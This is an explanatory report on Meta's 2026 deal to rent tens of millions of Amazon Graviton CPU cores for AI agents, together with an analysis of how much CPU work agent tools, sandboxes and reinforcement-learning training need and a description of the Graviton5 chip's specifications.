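# Meta's 2026 agreement to run AI agents on Amazon's Graviton processors

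## What did Meta and Amazon agree to?

On 24 April 2026, Meta and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced that Meta would run part of its computing on Graviton, a general-purpose processor that Amazon designs for its own data centres. Meta is renting tens of millions of processor cores over several years. The machines stay in AWS buildings, most of them in the United States. Both companies presented running AI agents as the main purpose of the deal.

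Graviton is a central processing unit (CPU), the kind of chip that runs operating systems, databases and ordinary programs. A CPU contains cores, units that can each work on a different task at the same time, and Graviton5, the newest version, has 192 of them. AI companies spend far more on accelerators, chips that handle the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from Nvidia. Amazon makes its own accelerators, called Trainium. Accelerators do most of the calculation in training, when a developer builds a model by adjusting it against large amounts of data, and usually in inference, when the finished model answers questions. CPUs coordinate the GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026), and they can run the tools that AI agents use.

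An AI agent is a model working in a loop. It chooses an action, has ordinary software carry it out, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. An agent repairing a program might search the files, change one, run the tests, find that two still fail and go back to the files. The model runs mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, but the searching and testing are ordinary computing that runs on CPUs. A company that wants to offer agents to billions of people may therefore need many CPUs as well as many GPUs.

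A company that needs computing power can buy servers and put them in its own buildings, as Meta does on a very large scale, or it can rent from a cloud provider, which owns the machines and supplies the building, electricity and network. Cloud providers rent out computing in units that AWS calls instances. An instance is either a whole server or a virtual portion of one, and customers pay for it by the hour or under a longer contract. Meta has signed a long contract. It receives no chips, as TechRadar's *'Tens of millions of Graviton cores'* pointed out, and its payments also cover the power, floor space, networking and management software around the cores.

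### What the companies announced

On the day of the announcement, Amazon published a short press release and a longer article, and Meta published a post. They contain few terms of the agreement. The deployment starts with tens of millions of Graviton cores and can expand, and it makes Meta one of the largest Graviton customers in the world. Almost everything else in the three texts describes the chip or explains why agents need CPUs.

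Meta agreed to rent the processors, which Amazon would own and operate, though neither company used the word "rent". Amazon wrote in its press release that Meta would "deploy" the processors, and Meta wrote that it was bringing the cores into its "compute portfolio". Both phrases could also describe a purchase, which probably explains some of the confusion that followed. The rental is clear from the technical part of the longer article, where Amazon described Meta's access in terms of instances, with the network and storage devices that AWS customers ordinarily get. Amazon also mentioned bare-metal instances, which give the customer direct access to the server's hardware. Meta could use these to run its own virtual machines and decide how to divide the hardware among its programs.

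The deal's stated purpose is broad. Amazon named four kinds of agent work that rely on CPUs: real-time reasoning, code generation, search and the orchestration of multi-step tasks. Orchestration software schedules an agent's steps and passes data between the model and its tools. In the longer article, Amazon added the training of frontier models to the list, having written a little earlier that GPUs remain essential for training. The two statements are compatible because training also involves work for CPUs. Amazon then wrote that the chips will power "various workloads at Meta, including supporting the company's AI efforts". That wording makes AI one use among several. A core that can run an agent's tools can also run a database or the web servers behind Instagram, and the announcements don't commit Meta to any particular mix of uses.

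Amazon (2026) narrowed the description within weeks, in its first-quarter results. It told investors that the cores were for the CPU-intensive work behind Meta's agents and left out the "various workloads". This one-sentence summary is weak evidence that the contract limits how Meta can use the cores. The safest reading is that both companies cite agents as the reason for the deal's size, and that Meta can use the cores as it likes.

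Meta's post, unlike Amazon's texts, states a general policy, which Meta called a "portfolio approach". Meta says it builds its own data centres and hardware and also rents from cloud providers because no single chip design can serve every workload efficiently. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, called diversifying its sources of computing "a strategic imperative". The Graviton contract is one of several large ones that Meta signed in the first months of 2026.

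### What Amazon's executive told reporters

The deal's duration and rough value come from interviews, mainly with Nafea Bshara, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon who co-founded Annapurna Labs, the company's chip design unit. He told Reuters that the deal would span multiple years and be worth billions of dollars (Nellis, 2026, *Meta strikes deal with Amazon's cloud unit to use its CPU chips*). Bshara also spoke to Bloomberg, which described a multibillion-dollar, multiyear deal in which Meta would rent hundreds of thousands of chips (*Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI*, 2026).

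The agreement runs for at least three years, according to a report by the television network CNBC that Quartz relayed. The Next Web's *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal for Amazon Graviton5 chips* also gives the three-year minimum and adds that most of the capacity will be in American data centres, but it names no source for the location. The same article quotes Bshara as saying that Meta picked Graviton5 "for price performance" although it had many other suppliers to choose from. Explaining the price to Reuters, Bshara said that AWS buys the chips directly from the manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and passes the saving on to customers.

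Bshara's basic claims are probably sound, although Bshara speaks for Amazon, which has an interest in making the contract sound large, especially for a chip it wants others to adopt. Bshara gave compatible accounts to several news organisations on the same day, and a company that reports to shareholders takes a risk if one of its vice presidents invents a multibillion-dollar sale. But the claims are imprecise enough to fit a contract worth $3 billion over three years or one worth $30 billion over six. The phrase "at least three years" sets a minimum length but no end date. Bshara also did not make clear whether the billions cover only the initial tens of millions of cores or also the expansion the agreement allows.

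### What they have not disclosed

Neither company has published a price. Chain Store Age's *Facebook parent Meta signs ‘multi-billion’ dollar agreement with Amazon* reported that the two had not disclosed the financial terms, and Quartz reported the same of Amazon. AWS lists hourly prices for ordinary customers, but a buyer of this size negotiates its own, possibly at a large discount.

The number of cores is almost as uncertain as the price. "Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million, a more than fourfold difference in computing capacity and presumably in cost. The companies have not published a schedule either. Both wrote that the deployment "starts" with tens of millions of cores, which could mean that Amazon had them ready in April or that it would install them over a year or more as chips were produced. The companies also have not given the mix of chip generations. Their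 announcements give the total in "Graviton cores" and praise Graviton5. Reuters named Graviton5 as the chip in the deal, so most of the capacity is presumably of that generation, but neither company has said that all of it is.

The terms on which Meta could leave may matter more than any of these. Some cloud customers pay only for what they use and can stop at short notice. Others get a lower price by promising a minimum payment over a fixed period, whether or not they use the machines. If Meta made such a promise, it would bear the risk of idle capacity, and Amazon could order chips and build data centres with some confidence. Without one, "billions of dollars" would be closer to a forecast of Meta's spending than to an obligation. A contract that runs for at least three years and involves tens of millions of cores very likely includes some minimum, because Amazon would otherwise be reserving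 all that capacity with no guarantee of payment. No one outside the two companies can say how large that minimum is.

The "flexibility to expand" is similarly unclear. It could be an option that binds Amazon to hold more capacity for Meta at an agreed price, which would be worth a lot of money if CPUs are scarce. It could also be just an invitation to order more, which any good customer has anyway and which would be worth very little in a shortage.

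The companies have not disclosed how Meta will divide the cores among its workloads. Meta could use them for tools for its public-facing agents, isolated environments where its programmers' agents run code, practice tasks that train new models, or services unrelated to AI. Using the deal to measure how much CPU capacity agents need would require knowing those proportions.

### Cores, chips and a wrong date

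Several accounts of the deal contain errors, and one error overstates the deal's size almost two hundredfold. The companies announced tens of millions of cores, but AWSInsider's *Meta Keeps Chipping Away, Pens New AWS Deal* (2026) said Meta would use "tens of millions" of Graviton chips, and Chain Store Age made the same mistake. Each Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, so tens of millions of chips would have at least about two billion cores. The actual number of chips cannot be much above half a million, which is consistent with Bloomberg's figure of hundreds of thousands.

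A correction at the foot of Quartz's article states that Meta agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton processors, "not hundreds of thousands". The earlier figure was right for processors, and the tens of millions in the announcement were cores. Quartz evidently noticed that the two figures differed but not that they were in different units. The article mentions tens of millions of processors in one paragraph and tens of millions of cores in the next.

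Graviton functions as an ordinary CPU, even if many customers now run AI software on it, so the phrase "Custom AI Chips" in AWSInsider's headline suits Trainium but not Graviton. Amazon is also still acting as Meta's cloud provider, with a different processor inside the machines. The same article wrongly describes a shift from Meta using AWS as a cloud provider to Amazon supplying it with chips.

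The announcement came on Friday 24 April, not on a Thursday as The Next Web reported. Reuters and Bloomberg both published that Friday, and Nellis's report names the weekday. The error is harmless, but it is some reason for caution about details found only in The Next Web, such as the share of the capacity in the United States. The article is also slightly inconsistent about that share, since it first describes the chips as running in data centres "across the United States" and later limits this to a majority.

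### Earlier dealings between the two companies

Meta was already an AWS customer. Bshara told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that Meta had rented Nvidia GPUs from AWS since 2017 and had used Graviton chips on a small scale. So Meta's engineers had some experience of running their software on Graviton before the company committed to tens of millions of cores. That experience matters because Graviton uses the instruction set (the basic operations a processor can carry out) of the British chip designer Arm. Programs compiled for the Intel and AMD processors common in data centres do not run on it directly, and a company has to rebuild and test them first.

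The third connection is Bedrock, an AWS service through which customers pay to use AI models from many developers without handling the hardware. Amazon called Meta a Bedrock customer "at scale" in both the April announcement and its first-quarter results. This is a little surprising because Meta develops its own models, and neither company has explained which models Meta uses on Bedrock or for what. Bedrock is separate from the Graviton agreement, which gives Meta processors to run its own software rather than answers from models that Amazon operates.

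The April agreement is larger than Meta's earlier deals with AWS and has a different focus. For nine years Meta had gone to AWS for accelerators, which were scarce during the AI boom, but this multibillion-dollar commitment is for general-purpose chips.

### Since April

Neither company has published how many cores Meta is running, and the chip's availability gives only a rough idea of the pace. In April, according to The Next Web, AWS offered Graviton5 only in a preview of one instance family, M9g, with two more families due later in the year. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut*, reported that the chip arrived in the M9g and M9gd instances on 10 June, almost seven weeks after the announcement. Meta could have started earlier, since large customers often get hardware before everyone else. Still, a chip that was in preview in April is unlikely to have already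 been installed in data centres in the hundreds of thousands, and a gradual build-up over the rest of 2026 and beyond seems much more likely than a full deployment at the start.

In its third-quarter results, published on 29 October, Amazon (2026) listed "new AWS agreements" with more than twenty organisations, starting with Meta. The list covered highlights since the previous results, so this cannot simply be the April deal, which Amazon had reported two quarters earlier. The scope of the new agreement is not public. It might be the expansion that the April announcement allowed for, but it might equally concern accelerators, Bedrock or something smaller. Meta's place at the top of the list gives little indication, since the other names range from OpenAI and Nvidia to NATO and a university medical centre in New York, and Amazon gave no value for any of the agreements.

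Amazon's accounts do not resolve this. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter. If the Graviton contract were worth $6 billion over three years, it would bring in about half a billion dollars a quarter, or roughly 1% of those sales, which would be too little to distinguish from other customers' purchases. Amazon's management told investors that customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the earnings call. Meta's contract is presumably part of that growth, but the figure combines the two chip families, and Trainium has very large customers of its own, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

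## Which parts of an AI agent's work run on CPUs?

Nearly everything in an agent apart from the model normally runs on CPUs. This includes the software that writes the prompts, the programs the agent uses, and the isolated environments, called sandboxes, that keep its mistakes away from other files and machines. The amount of CPU work varies widely. Tools take about a tenth of the time in some tasks and almost nine tenths in others, and a tool can run for a long time while hardly using a core. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support Amazon's basic claim that agents need CPUs, but they also suggest that a typical coding agent uses less than a quarter of one core on average.

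### One coding task, step by step

If a developer asks an agent to fix a program that gets leap years wrong, orchestration software running on a CPU first assembles a prompt. The prompt combines the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and anything the agent has already found. A CPU usually also splits this text into tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input. The accelerator can't start running the model for this agent until it receives the prompt.

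AI agents take in long prompts and produce short answers. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on a large agent platform. The median input was about 70,000 tokens and the median output was 188. Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so the platform could reuse stored calculations for a median of 98% of the input, and the accelerators had to process only the new part.

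The accelerator then runs inference, which *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt, and the speed of this phase depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the speed of its memory matters more. Meanwhile, the sandbox containing the developer's program waits on a CPU server, using memory but almost no core time.

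In this case the model's answer is a request to run the program's tests. The request is only text, and a CPU has to carry it out. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the orchestration software reads the tool's name and arguments, starts a new process inside the sandbox and later collects the result.

The tests then run on one or more CPU cores. The model can't continue this repair until they finish, but a busy service can use the accelerator for other users' requests in the meantime. The accelerator must either keep the session's stored calculations in its memory or discard them and repeat the work later. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these stored calculations can reach 11 GB for one session of a coding agent.

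When the tests finish, the orchestration software adds their output to the prompt, perhaps after shortening it, and the next turn begins. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median time between the starts of consecutive requests was 8.3 seconds when an agent was using tools without human input.

A repair can take dozens of these turns. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 7 to 37 turns on three sets of programming problems. The work in each turn also varies widely. In the AgentCgroup experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that reading or editing a file took less than half a second, while shell commands, which run other programs, averaged four to six seconds. Running tests took 73% of the shell time with one model and 45% with another. A core that serves a single agent therefore gets short bursts of heavy work between long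 pauses.

### How much of the delay comes from tools?

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the delay divides between the model and its tools in five agent systems run on two machines. One machine had a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace processor, which, like Graviton, uses Arm's instruction set, and a faster GPU, the H200.

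The tool share was highest for an agent that answers questions from a 115 GB collection of documents. Searching the collection took 81% to 83% of the time on the Intel machine and up to 89% on the Grace machine. A chemistry agent spent 85% to 88% of its time calculating the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, but with medium-sized molecules the model took more than half of the time. A web research agent spent 40% to 55% of its time summarising pages with a conventional program that runs on the CPU. The tool share was lowest for Toolformer, a system that solves mathematics problems using an outside calculator service. The model took 88% of the time on the Intel machine and 77% on the Grace machine.

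Coding fell in the middle. On the Intel machine, shell commands and Python programs took 25% of the time on one set of problems and 38% on another. On the Grace machine, their share rose to as much as 65%, mainly because the H200 finished the model's part sooner. Any faster accelerator raises this share, because it shortens only the model's part of the task.

Whether a faster model or faster tools would save more time depends on how a task's time is divided between them. If a task lasts 10 seconds, with 8.8 spent on tools and 1.2 on the model, doubling the speed of the tools saves 4.4 seconds, while even an infinitely fast model would save only 1.2. The result reverses for a coding task like those that Choi and colleagues ran, in which local tools took 39% of the time and the model nearly all the rest. In 10 seconds of that work, a model twice as fast would save about 3 seconds and tools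 twice as fast about 2.

The 8.8 seconds correspond to the best-known finding of the study by Raj and colleagues, that tools take up to 88% of the delay. That figure applies to tasks dominated by tools, and some of the team's choices raised it. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards and answer quickly. Their document search compared each question with the whole collection, whereas many services use a faster approximate method. They had reasons for both choices, including the full search's greater accuracy, but tools would take a smaller share of the delay with a large model and an approximate search. Two of the five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

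Another study supports the general finding. Chang and colleagues tested ten agent applications, most of them with much larger models. In five, tools and sandboxes caused most of the delay or about as much as the model did. They also gave a single assistant six kinds of request. The model took up to 90% of the time for some kinds, such as questions about films, and tools took up to 84% for others, such as questions about maps. An average across agents would hide that difference, so an operator can't work out how many CPUs it needs without knowing what its users ask for.

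Some of the time an agent spends using tools goes to work that runs on GPUs. One agent that conducts machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments, many of which used GPUs. Its GPU-equipped sandboxes made up more than 99% of the estimated cost of a request.

### Many agents on one server

A cloud server handles many requests at once, and CPUs do this less well than GPUs. A GPU can process a large batch of requests together with only a small loss of speed. On a CPU, each extra tool needs its own share of the cores, and when there are more running programs than cores, they take turns using the cores and slow each other down.

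When Raj and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the coding agent's total output grew by only 15% to 18%, and the web research agent's by at most 5%. The average shell command took 1.5 times as long on the Intel processor and 1.9 times as long on Grace, while the average call to the model took only 1.06 to 1.18 times as long. The GPU was also idle for much of the time because the whole batch was using tools at once. In a system like this, a shortage of CPU capacity leaves the more expensive GPU underused.

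Energy use follows the same pattern. On the Grace machine, the CPU's share of dynamic energy (the energy used beyond the chips' idle draw) was 61% for document search but only 11% to 18% for Toolformer. For the coding agent, it was 10% to 16% with up to eight simultaneous requests and rose to 33% with 128. These figures come from one machine and exclude the idle draw, which was about 140 watts for each of the two chips. They are still large enough to matter to anyone planning a data centre's power supply on the assumption that accelerators use nearly all of it.

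Better scheduling recovered much of the lost speed without any new hardware. The team designed two methods. The first splits a batch of 128 requests into two groups of 64, which keeps the number of running tools close to the number of cores. When the first group finishes with its tools and moves to the GPU, the second group starts on the CPU, so both chips are busy. This cut the web research agent's median delay by a factor of up to 1.7, though the slowest requests waited somewhat longer. The second method, for a continuous stream of requests, limits the number in progress to 64 instead of 256. At 13 new requests a second, the limit raised output by a factor of 1.7 and cut the median total delay, including time in the queue, by a factor of 1.6.

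The second method is for services that receive some requests that mostly need the CPU and others that mostly need the GPU. It gives each kind its own places in the system and adds a small shared reserve, so a rush of one kind can't block the other. The median delay for the less common kind fell by a factor of up to 2.4, with little loss for the more common kind.

These gains imply that some apparent shortages of cores are scheduling problems, which an operator can fix more cheaply than by renting servers. But the right fix depends on the type of work. When Choi and colleagues limited the number of running tools to the number of cores, the delay for document search fell by a factor of 3.2, while the delay for coding rose by a factor of 2.8. Coding tools spent more time in the queue than they saved from the reduced competition.

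### Why delay overstates the need for cores

A program waiting for a reply from a website uses almost no processing power, because the operating system gives the core to another program until the reply arrives. If the 8.8 seconds of tool work in the earlier example were all calculation on one core, that core could handle only one such task at a time. If the tool instead calculated for 0.2 seconds and waited 8.6 seconds for a web page, the same core could in principle serve 44 of these tools at once. The user would notice the same delay in both cases, but doubling the number of cores would barely help in the second.

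Two of the studies measured both elapsed time and CPU use:

| Task | Time spent in local tools | Average CPU use, as a share of one core | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a local document collection | 62% | 86% | Choi and colleagues |
| Web search | 10.5% | 14% | Choi and colleagues |
| Coding with Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 22% | Choi and colleagues |
| Coding with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 13% | Zheng and colleagues (AgentCgroup) |
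| Coding with GLM-4.7-Flash | 35% | 8% | Zheng and colleagues (AgentCgroup) |

Web search was among the slowest tasks in the first study and used the least CPU, because the agent spent about half its time waiting for outside web services. In the last two rows, the agent with GLM-4.7-Flash spent a larger share of its time in tools than the one with Claude Haiku 4.5, yet it used less CPU.

AgentCgroup attributes 55% to 60% of the total time to work outside the model. More than half of that time was set-up, in which the server prepared the sandbox and started the agent's software, and the table leaves it out. Set-up is real work, but an operator can do much of it in advance or reuse sandboxes, so the figure supports buying CPUs less strongly than it may seem.

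In those experiments, memory was a tighter limit than processing power. A coding sandbox needed about 185 MB most of the time but 2 to 4 GB at its peak. The 24-core test machine had 128 GB of memory, enough for 32 to 64 agents if each had its peak amount reserved. Those agents would have used at most 36% of the machine's CPU capacity.

Cloud providers rent out cores and memory together, so a large order for cores can partly reflect a need for memory. An AWS server with Graviton3, an older version of Amazon's chip, has 64 cores and 128 GB of memory. If that memory is only enough for 32 to 64 agents, the customer pays for one or two cores per agent, although the average agent in the AgentCgroup study used about a tenth of a core.

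*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how closely agents can share this same kind of Graviton3 server. Reserving all the CPU and memory that each scientific task might need left the server's average CPU use at only 23% over six hours. The paper's system, also called TideSand, lets many more sandboxes share the cores. If the cores are busy when the model requests a tool, TideSand briefly delays the model's answer, which looks to the agent like a slow model. When memory runs short, it moves the contents of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores them before they are needed. With TideSand, the server completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as it did with full reservations.

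This packing has a limit. When Li and colleagues admitted sandboxes to the server with weaker controls, tools often ran at the same time and slowed down. The slowdown does little harm if an agent only needs to know whether a test passed, but it misleads an agent that measures a program's running time to make it faster. On one such benchmark, the scores of identical programs changed by an average of 77% with the weaker controls, against 4% with TideSand. Some agents therefore need cores to be free when their tools run, even if average use is low.

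The sandbox's share of an agent's cost also depends on the model. Li and colleagues calculated that CPU and memory made up 16% of the cost of running an agent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on a set of difficult terminal tasks, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly while the price of ordinary computing has hardly changed, so CPUs can account for a growing share of an agent's cost even if the agent uses no more CPU time.

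### Faster cores or more of them?

Extra cores help only when a tool can use them. When Choi and colleagues gave a stream of requests eight cores instead of two, the delay fell by a factor of 13 for document search but by only 4% for web search. For coding, it fell by a factor of 1.9 at the model's normal speed, but by less than 10% when the researchers made the model's answers take three times as long. Faster answers bring tool calls closer together, so the demand for cores rises as accelerators and models get faster, even if no one starts using more agents.

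In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues examined which processor features matter most to an individual agent. They recorded a model's answers on 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor, changing one setting at a time. The replay made the agent take identical steps in every test. They then subtracted the simulated GPU time.

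Clock speed, the number of cycles a core completes per second, had the largest effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the median task 1.15 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight agents on eight cores. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one made it at most 1.05 times as fast. Doubling memory speed changed the result by about 1%.

Even clock speed has a modest effect. If part of the work speeds up in proportion to the clock and the rest doesn't change, the results imply that about a quarter of the remaining time depended on the clock with one agent, and nearly half with eight. The other time presumably went on things like disks, networks and pauses within the programs, though the study doesn't separate them.

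Adiletta and colleagues suggest that chips with fewer, faster cores may suit agents when only a few run at once. That is plausible for a developer's own computer, but it is weak evidence about Meta's choice. The study used a desktop chip, a single model and one type of task, and it measured how long each agent took rather than how much work a server did for its price. A company with millions of agents can keep many cores busy even if each agent uses only one, and it will probably accept slightly slower cores if they are cheaper. However, running many agents on the same chip can slow each of them down. In the study's eight-agent test, the median task took about 20% longer than with one agent alone, even though each agent had its own core, because the cores share parts of the chip and the memory.

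### Sandboxes for training

Developers also need CPUs to train agents. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. For a coding model, each attempt is a complete agent session like the leap-year repair, with its own sandbox and many turns, and tests then score the result. Accelerators run the model during each attempt and use the scores to update it, while CPUs run the tools and most of the tests.

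The numbers are large because training requires many attempts at many tasks, which the developer wants to run at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training or evaluation job can request as many as 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of the company's sandbox system has about 160 servers with 30,000 cores in total. It starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has run about 380,000 at once.

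Demand for sandboxes has also grown quickly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) gives a figure of hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes for one cluster. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that training the newer model had raised demand to millions.

Slow sandboxes can delay the accelerators. In the simplest arrangement, the developer updates the model only when every attempt in a batch has a score. If one test suite takes ten minutes longer than the rest, the accelerators that perform the update are idle for those ten minutes. DeepSeek and others reduce the problem by starting new attempts as soon as old ones finish, which keeps the accelerators busier but also increases the number of open sandboxes. The start of a job can be a bottleneck too, since thousands of sandboxes need their files at the same moment. When Huang and colleagues had each sandbox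 download its files in advance instead of fetching them as needed, the work took 1.7 times as long. Because accelerators cost much more than CPUs, a developer has good reason to keep some spare CPU cores for these bursts.

Even so, training needs far fewer cores than sandboxes. Huang and colleagues describe CPU use as sparse because a sandbox often waits for the model to produce its next action. At its peak, DeepSeek's unit ran about 12 or 13 sandboxes per core. At that density, 5 million simultaneous sandboxes would need about 400,000 cores, or 2% of an order for 20 million. If each sandbox had its own core, they would need 5 million cores, or 25% of the order. Training could account for a large part of Meta's order only if Meta runs many more sandboxes than DeepSeek or gives each one much more computing power. The rest of the order would have to be for serving agents to the public or for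 work unrelated to agents.

### Is the work on Amazon's list CPU-intensive?

The measurements support some of Amazon's five examples of CPU-intensive work much better than others.

Real-time reasoning is the hardest to justify as CPU work. A model reasons by producing tokens, and in the experiments described above, that calculation ran on accelerators or was simulated as if it did. CPUs can run some models, but these studies don't test that use. In reasoning, the CPU usually prepares the input and schedules the requests, which can take a significant share of the time. Adiletta and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting the text into tokens took up to 49% of the wait for the first token of the answer, because the results of most of the other work were already stored. But that wait is only a small part of the time a long chain of reasoning takes, and the CPU's share of energy use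 was lowest in Toolformer, the system that relied most on its model.

The claim that code generation is "CPU-intensive" holds only for short bursts, and only if "code generation" includes running the code as well as writing it. The model writes the code on an accelerator, while compiling it, installing other software and running the tests happen on CPUs. These tasks can briefly occupy several cores, but average use over a whole session is much lower, between 8% and 22% of one core in the table above.

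How much of its operator's CPU an agent uses for search depends on where the search runs. An agent that searches a large collection on its operator's own servers uses more CPU than any other agent in these studies, and Amazon's description fits it completely. An agent that sends its query to an outside search company mostly waits while that company's processors run the search. A business that runs its own index, web crawler or database of posts and products would need the cores itself.

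Orchestration runs almost entirely on CPUs and depends less on accelerators than the other examples do. It also takes little computation. Choi and colleagues left it out of their detailed analysis because it generally causes no noticeable bottleneck, and in the AgentCgroup tests nearly all the large swings in resource use came from the tools. A company running a very large number of agents would need many cores for orchestration, but it would probably need many more for the programs that the agents start.

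Amazon's claim about training frontier models is true of reinforcement learning with tools, where hundreds of thousands of sandboxes may run on CPUs alongside the accelerators. But it is misleading about training in general, because the calculations that adjust the model run on accelerators.

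## What can the Graviton5 chip do?

Graviton5 is a large general-purpose server chip, and nearly all the features that suit it to AI agents also suit it to databases and websites. In independent tests, it outperformed its predecessor, Graviton4, by about 6% to 30% but mostly trailed comparable AMD chips. It can run small language models at a good speed but is too slow for large ones.

Amazon (2025) announced the chip on 4 December 2025 during re:Invent, the yearly AWS conference in Las Vegas. For the next six months, AWS offered it only in a preview that customers had to apply to join, according to Takakuni's *AWS Graviton 5-powered M9g EC2 instances have been released in preview* (2026). AWS made the chip generally available on 10 June 2026 in three American regions and Frankfurt (AWS, *Now available*). Techzine's *AWS deploys Graviton5 for memory-intensive workloads* reports that AWS later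 added the C9g and R9g instance families to the general-purpose M9g.

### Cores, cache and memory

Graviton5 has 192 Neoverse V3 cores, which Arm designs and licenses to other companies. Graviton4 had 96 of the older V2 cores. According to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), TSMC makes Graviton5 with a 3-nanometre process, and its cores sit on four chiplets, which are smaller pieces of silicon joined in one package. "3-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing. Newer generations fit more circuitry into the same area and use less energy for the same work.

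A core can process data much faster than main memory can supply it. One read from memory takes up to 100 nanoseconds, or about 330 cycles for a core running at 3.3 gigahertz. Chip designers therefore put caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data, next to the cores. SPEC (2026), an organisation that publishes standard computer benchmarks, lists 2 MB of second-level cache for each Graviton5 core and 192 MB of third-level (L3) cache for the whole chip. Graviton4 had 36 MB of L3 cache. Because the number of cores also doubled, L3 cache per core grew by less than the total, from 0.375 MB to 1 MB.

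Some articles give the L3 cache as 180 MB, which comes from multiplying Graviton4's 36 MB by Amazon's rounded "5x". Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils 192-core Graviton5 CPU with massive 180 MB L3 cache* used this calculation before the full specification was public.

Graviton5 reads its main memory through 12 modules, each of which makes 8.8 billion transfers a second. Each transfer carries 8 bytes, so the peak bandwidth is 12 × 8 × 8.8, or about 845 GB per second. This is consistent with the "800+" in TweakTown's *Amazon's Graviton5 processor will go head-to-head with Intel and AMD*. The same calculation for Graviton4, whose memory made 5.6 billion transfers a second, gives about 538 GB per second.

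Each chip has 57% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor, but twice as many cores share it, so bandwidth per core fell from 5.6 to 4.4 GB per second. AWS advertises the memory as the fastest in any cloud, but that describes the speed of the modules rather than the bandwidth available to each core. Tom's Hardware expected such a fall and suggested that the larger cache could make up for it, since a core doesn't need to access memory for data that is already in the cache.

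### Many programs on one chip

An operator that runs many agents puts hundreds of unrelated programs on one chip, and they compete for its L3 cache. If one program reads through a large file, it can push the others' data out of the cache, and their next reads go to slower main memory. Each program's speed therefore depends on what the others are doing. A larger cache means that data is pushed out less often.

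Graviton5's extra cache should help with the timing errors that Li and colleagues found on a crowded Graviton3 server, but AWS has published no customer tests of sandboxes running side by side.

The L3 cache may also be split between chiplets rather than fully shared. When an engineer at the Japanese consultancy Classmethod rented an M9g instance, the operating system reported 48 MB of L3 cache, according to Classmethod's *EC2 M9g instances (Graviton5) are now GA*. That is a quarter of the chip's 192 MB, so each chiplet probably has 48 cores and its own 48 MB of cache. If so, a program that fills the cache would mainly affect other programs on the same chiplet.

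Delay between cores matters when several cores work on the same data. For example, two parts of a database that need to change the same record must take turns, and each turn begins with a message between cores. AWS says Graviton5 cuts this delay by up to 33%. Takakuni, who summarised AWS's conference sessions, links the improvement to the move from two chips to one. A 192-core Graviton4 server has two 96-core chips, and messages between them take longer than messages within either. Amazon credited the larger cache instead when it announced the Meta deal. The move to one chip is the more convincing main cause, because a message that stays in one package has a shorter path.

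If this explanation is right, the benefit for agents would be limited, because a sandbox that uses one or two cores already fitted easily on one Graviton4 chip and exchanges little data with the sandboxes around it. The large databases and search indexes that agents query would benefit more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g Instances* cites a test in which the database company Cockroach Labs measured a 33% lower delay between cores and a 27% lower delay in its service.

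### How Meta would use the servers

Cloud providers divide servers with a hypervisor, software that lets several virtual machines share the hardware while keeping their data separate. The hypervisor and its network and storage software traditionally ran on the same CPU as the customers' programs and used some of its time. AWS moves most of this work to separate hardware, which it calls the Nitro System, and leaves nearly all the cores and memory for the customer. At Meta's scale, with an order of 20 million cores, every 1% of CPU time that Nitro frees equals the capacity of 200,000 cores.

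If Meta ran its own virtual machines on bare-metal servers, it could keep the software and security rules it already has in its own data centres. The bare-metal M9g instance has 192 cores, 768 GB of memory and a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection.

Memory would limit how many sandboxes many of these servers could run. In the AgentCgroup study, Zheng and colleagues found that coding sandboxes each needed 2 to 4 GB at their peak but only 185 MB most of the time. A server with 768 GB could hold roughly 200 to 400 sandboxes at peak use, or one or two per core, and about 4,000 at the lower figure. Packing software like TideSand could keep waiting sandboxes on the 11.4 TB of built-in solid-state storage in the M9gd version of the server. The plain M9g has only network disks.

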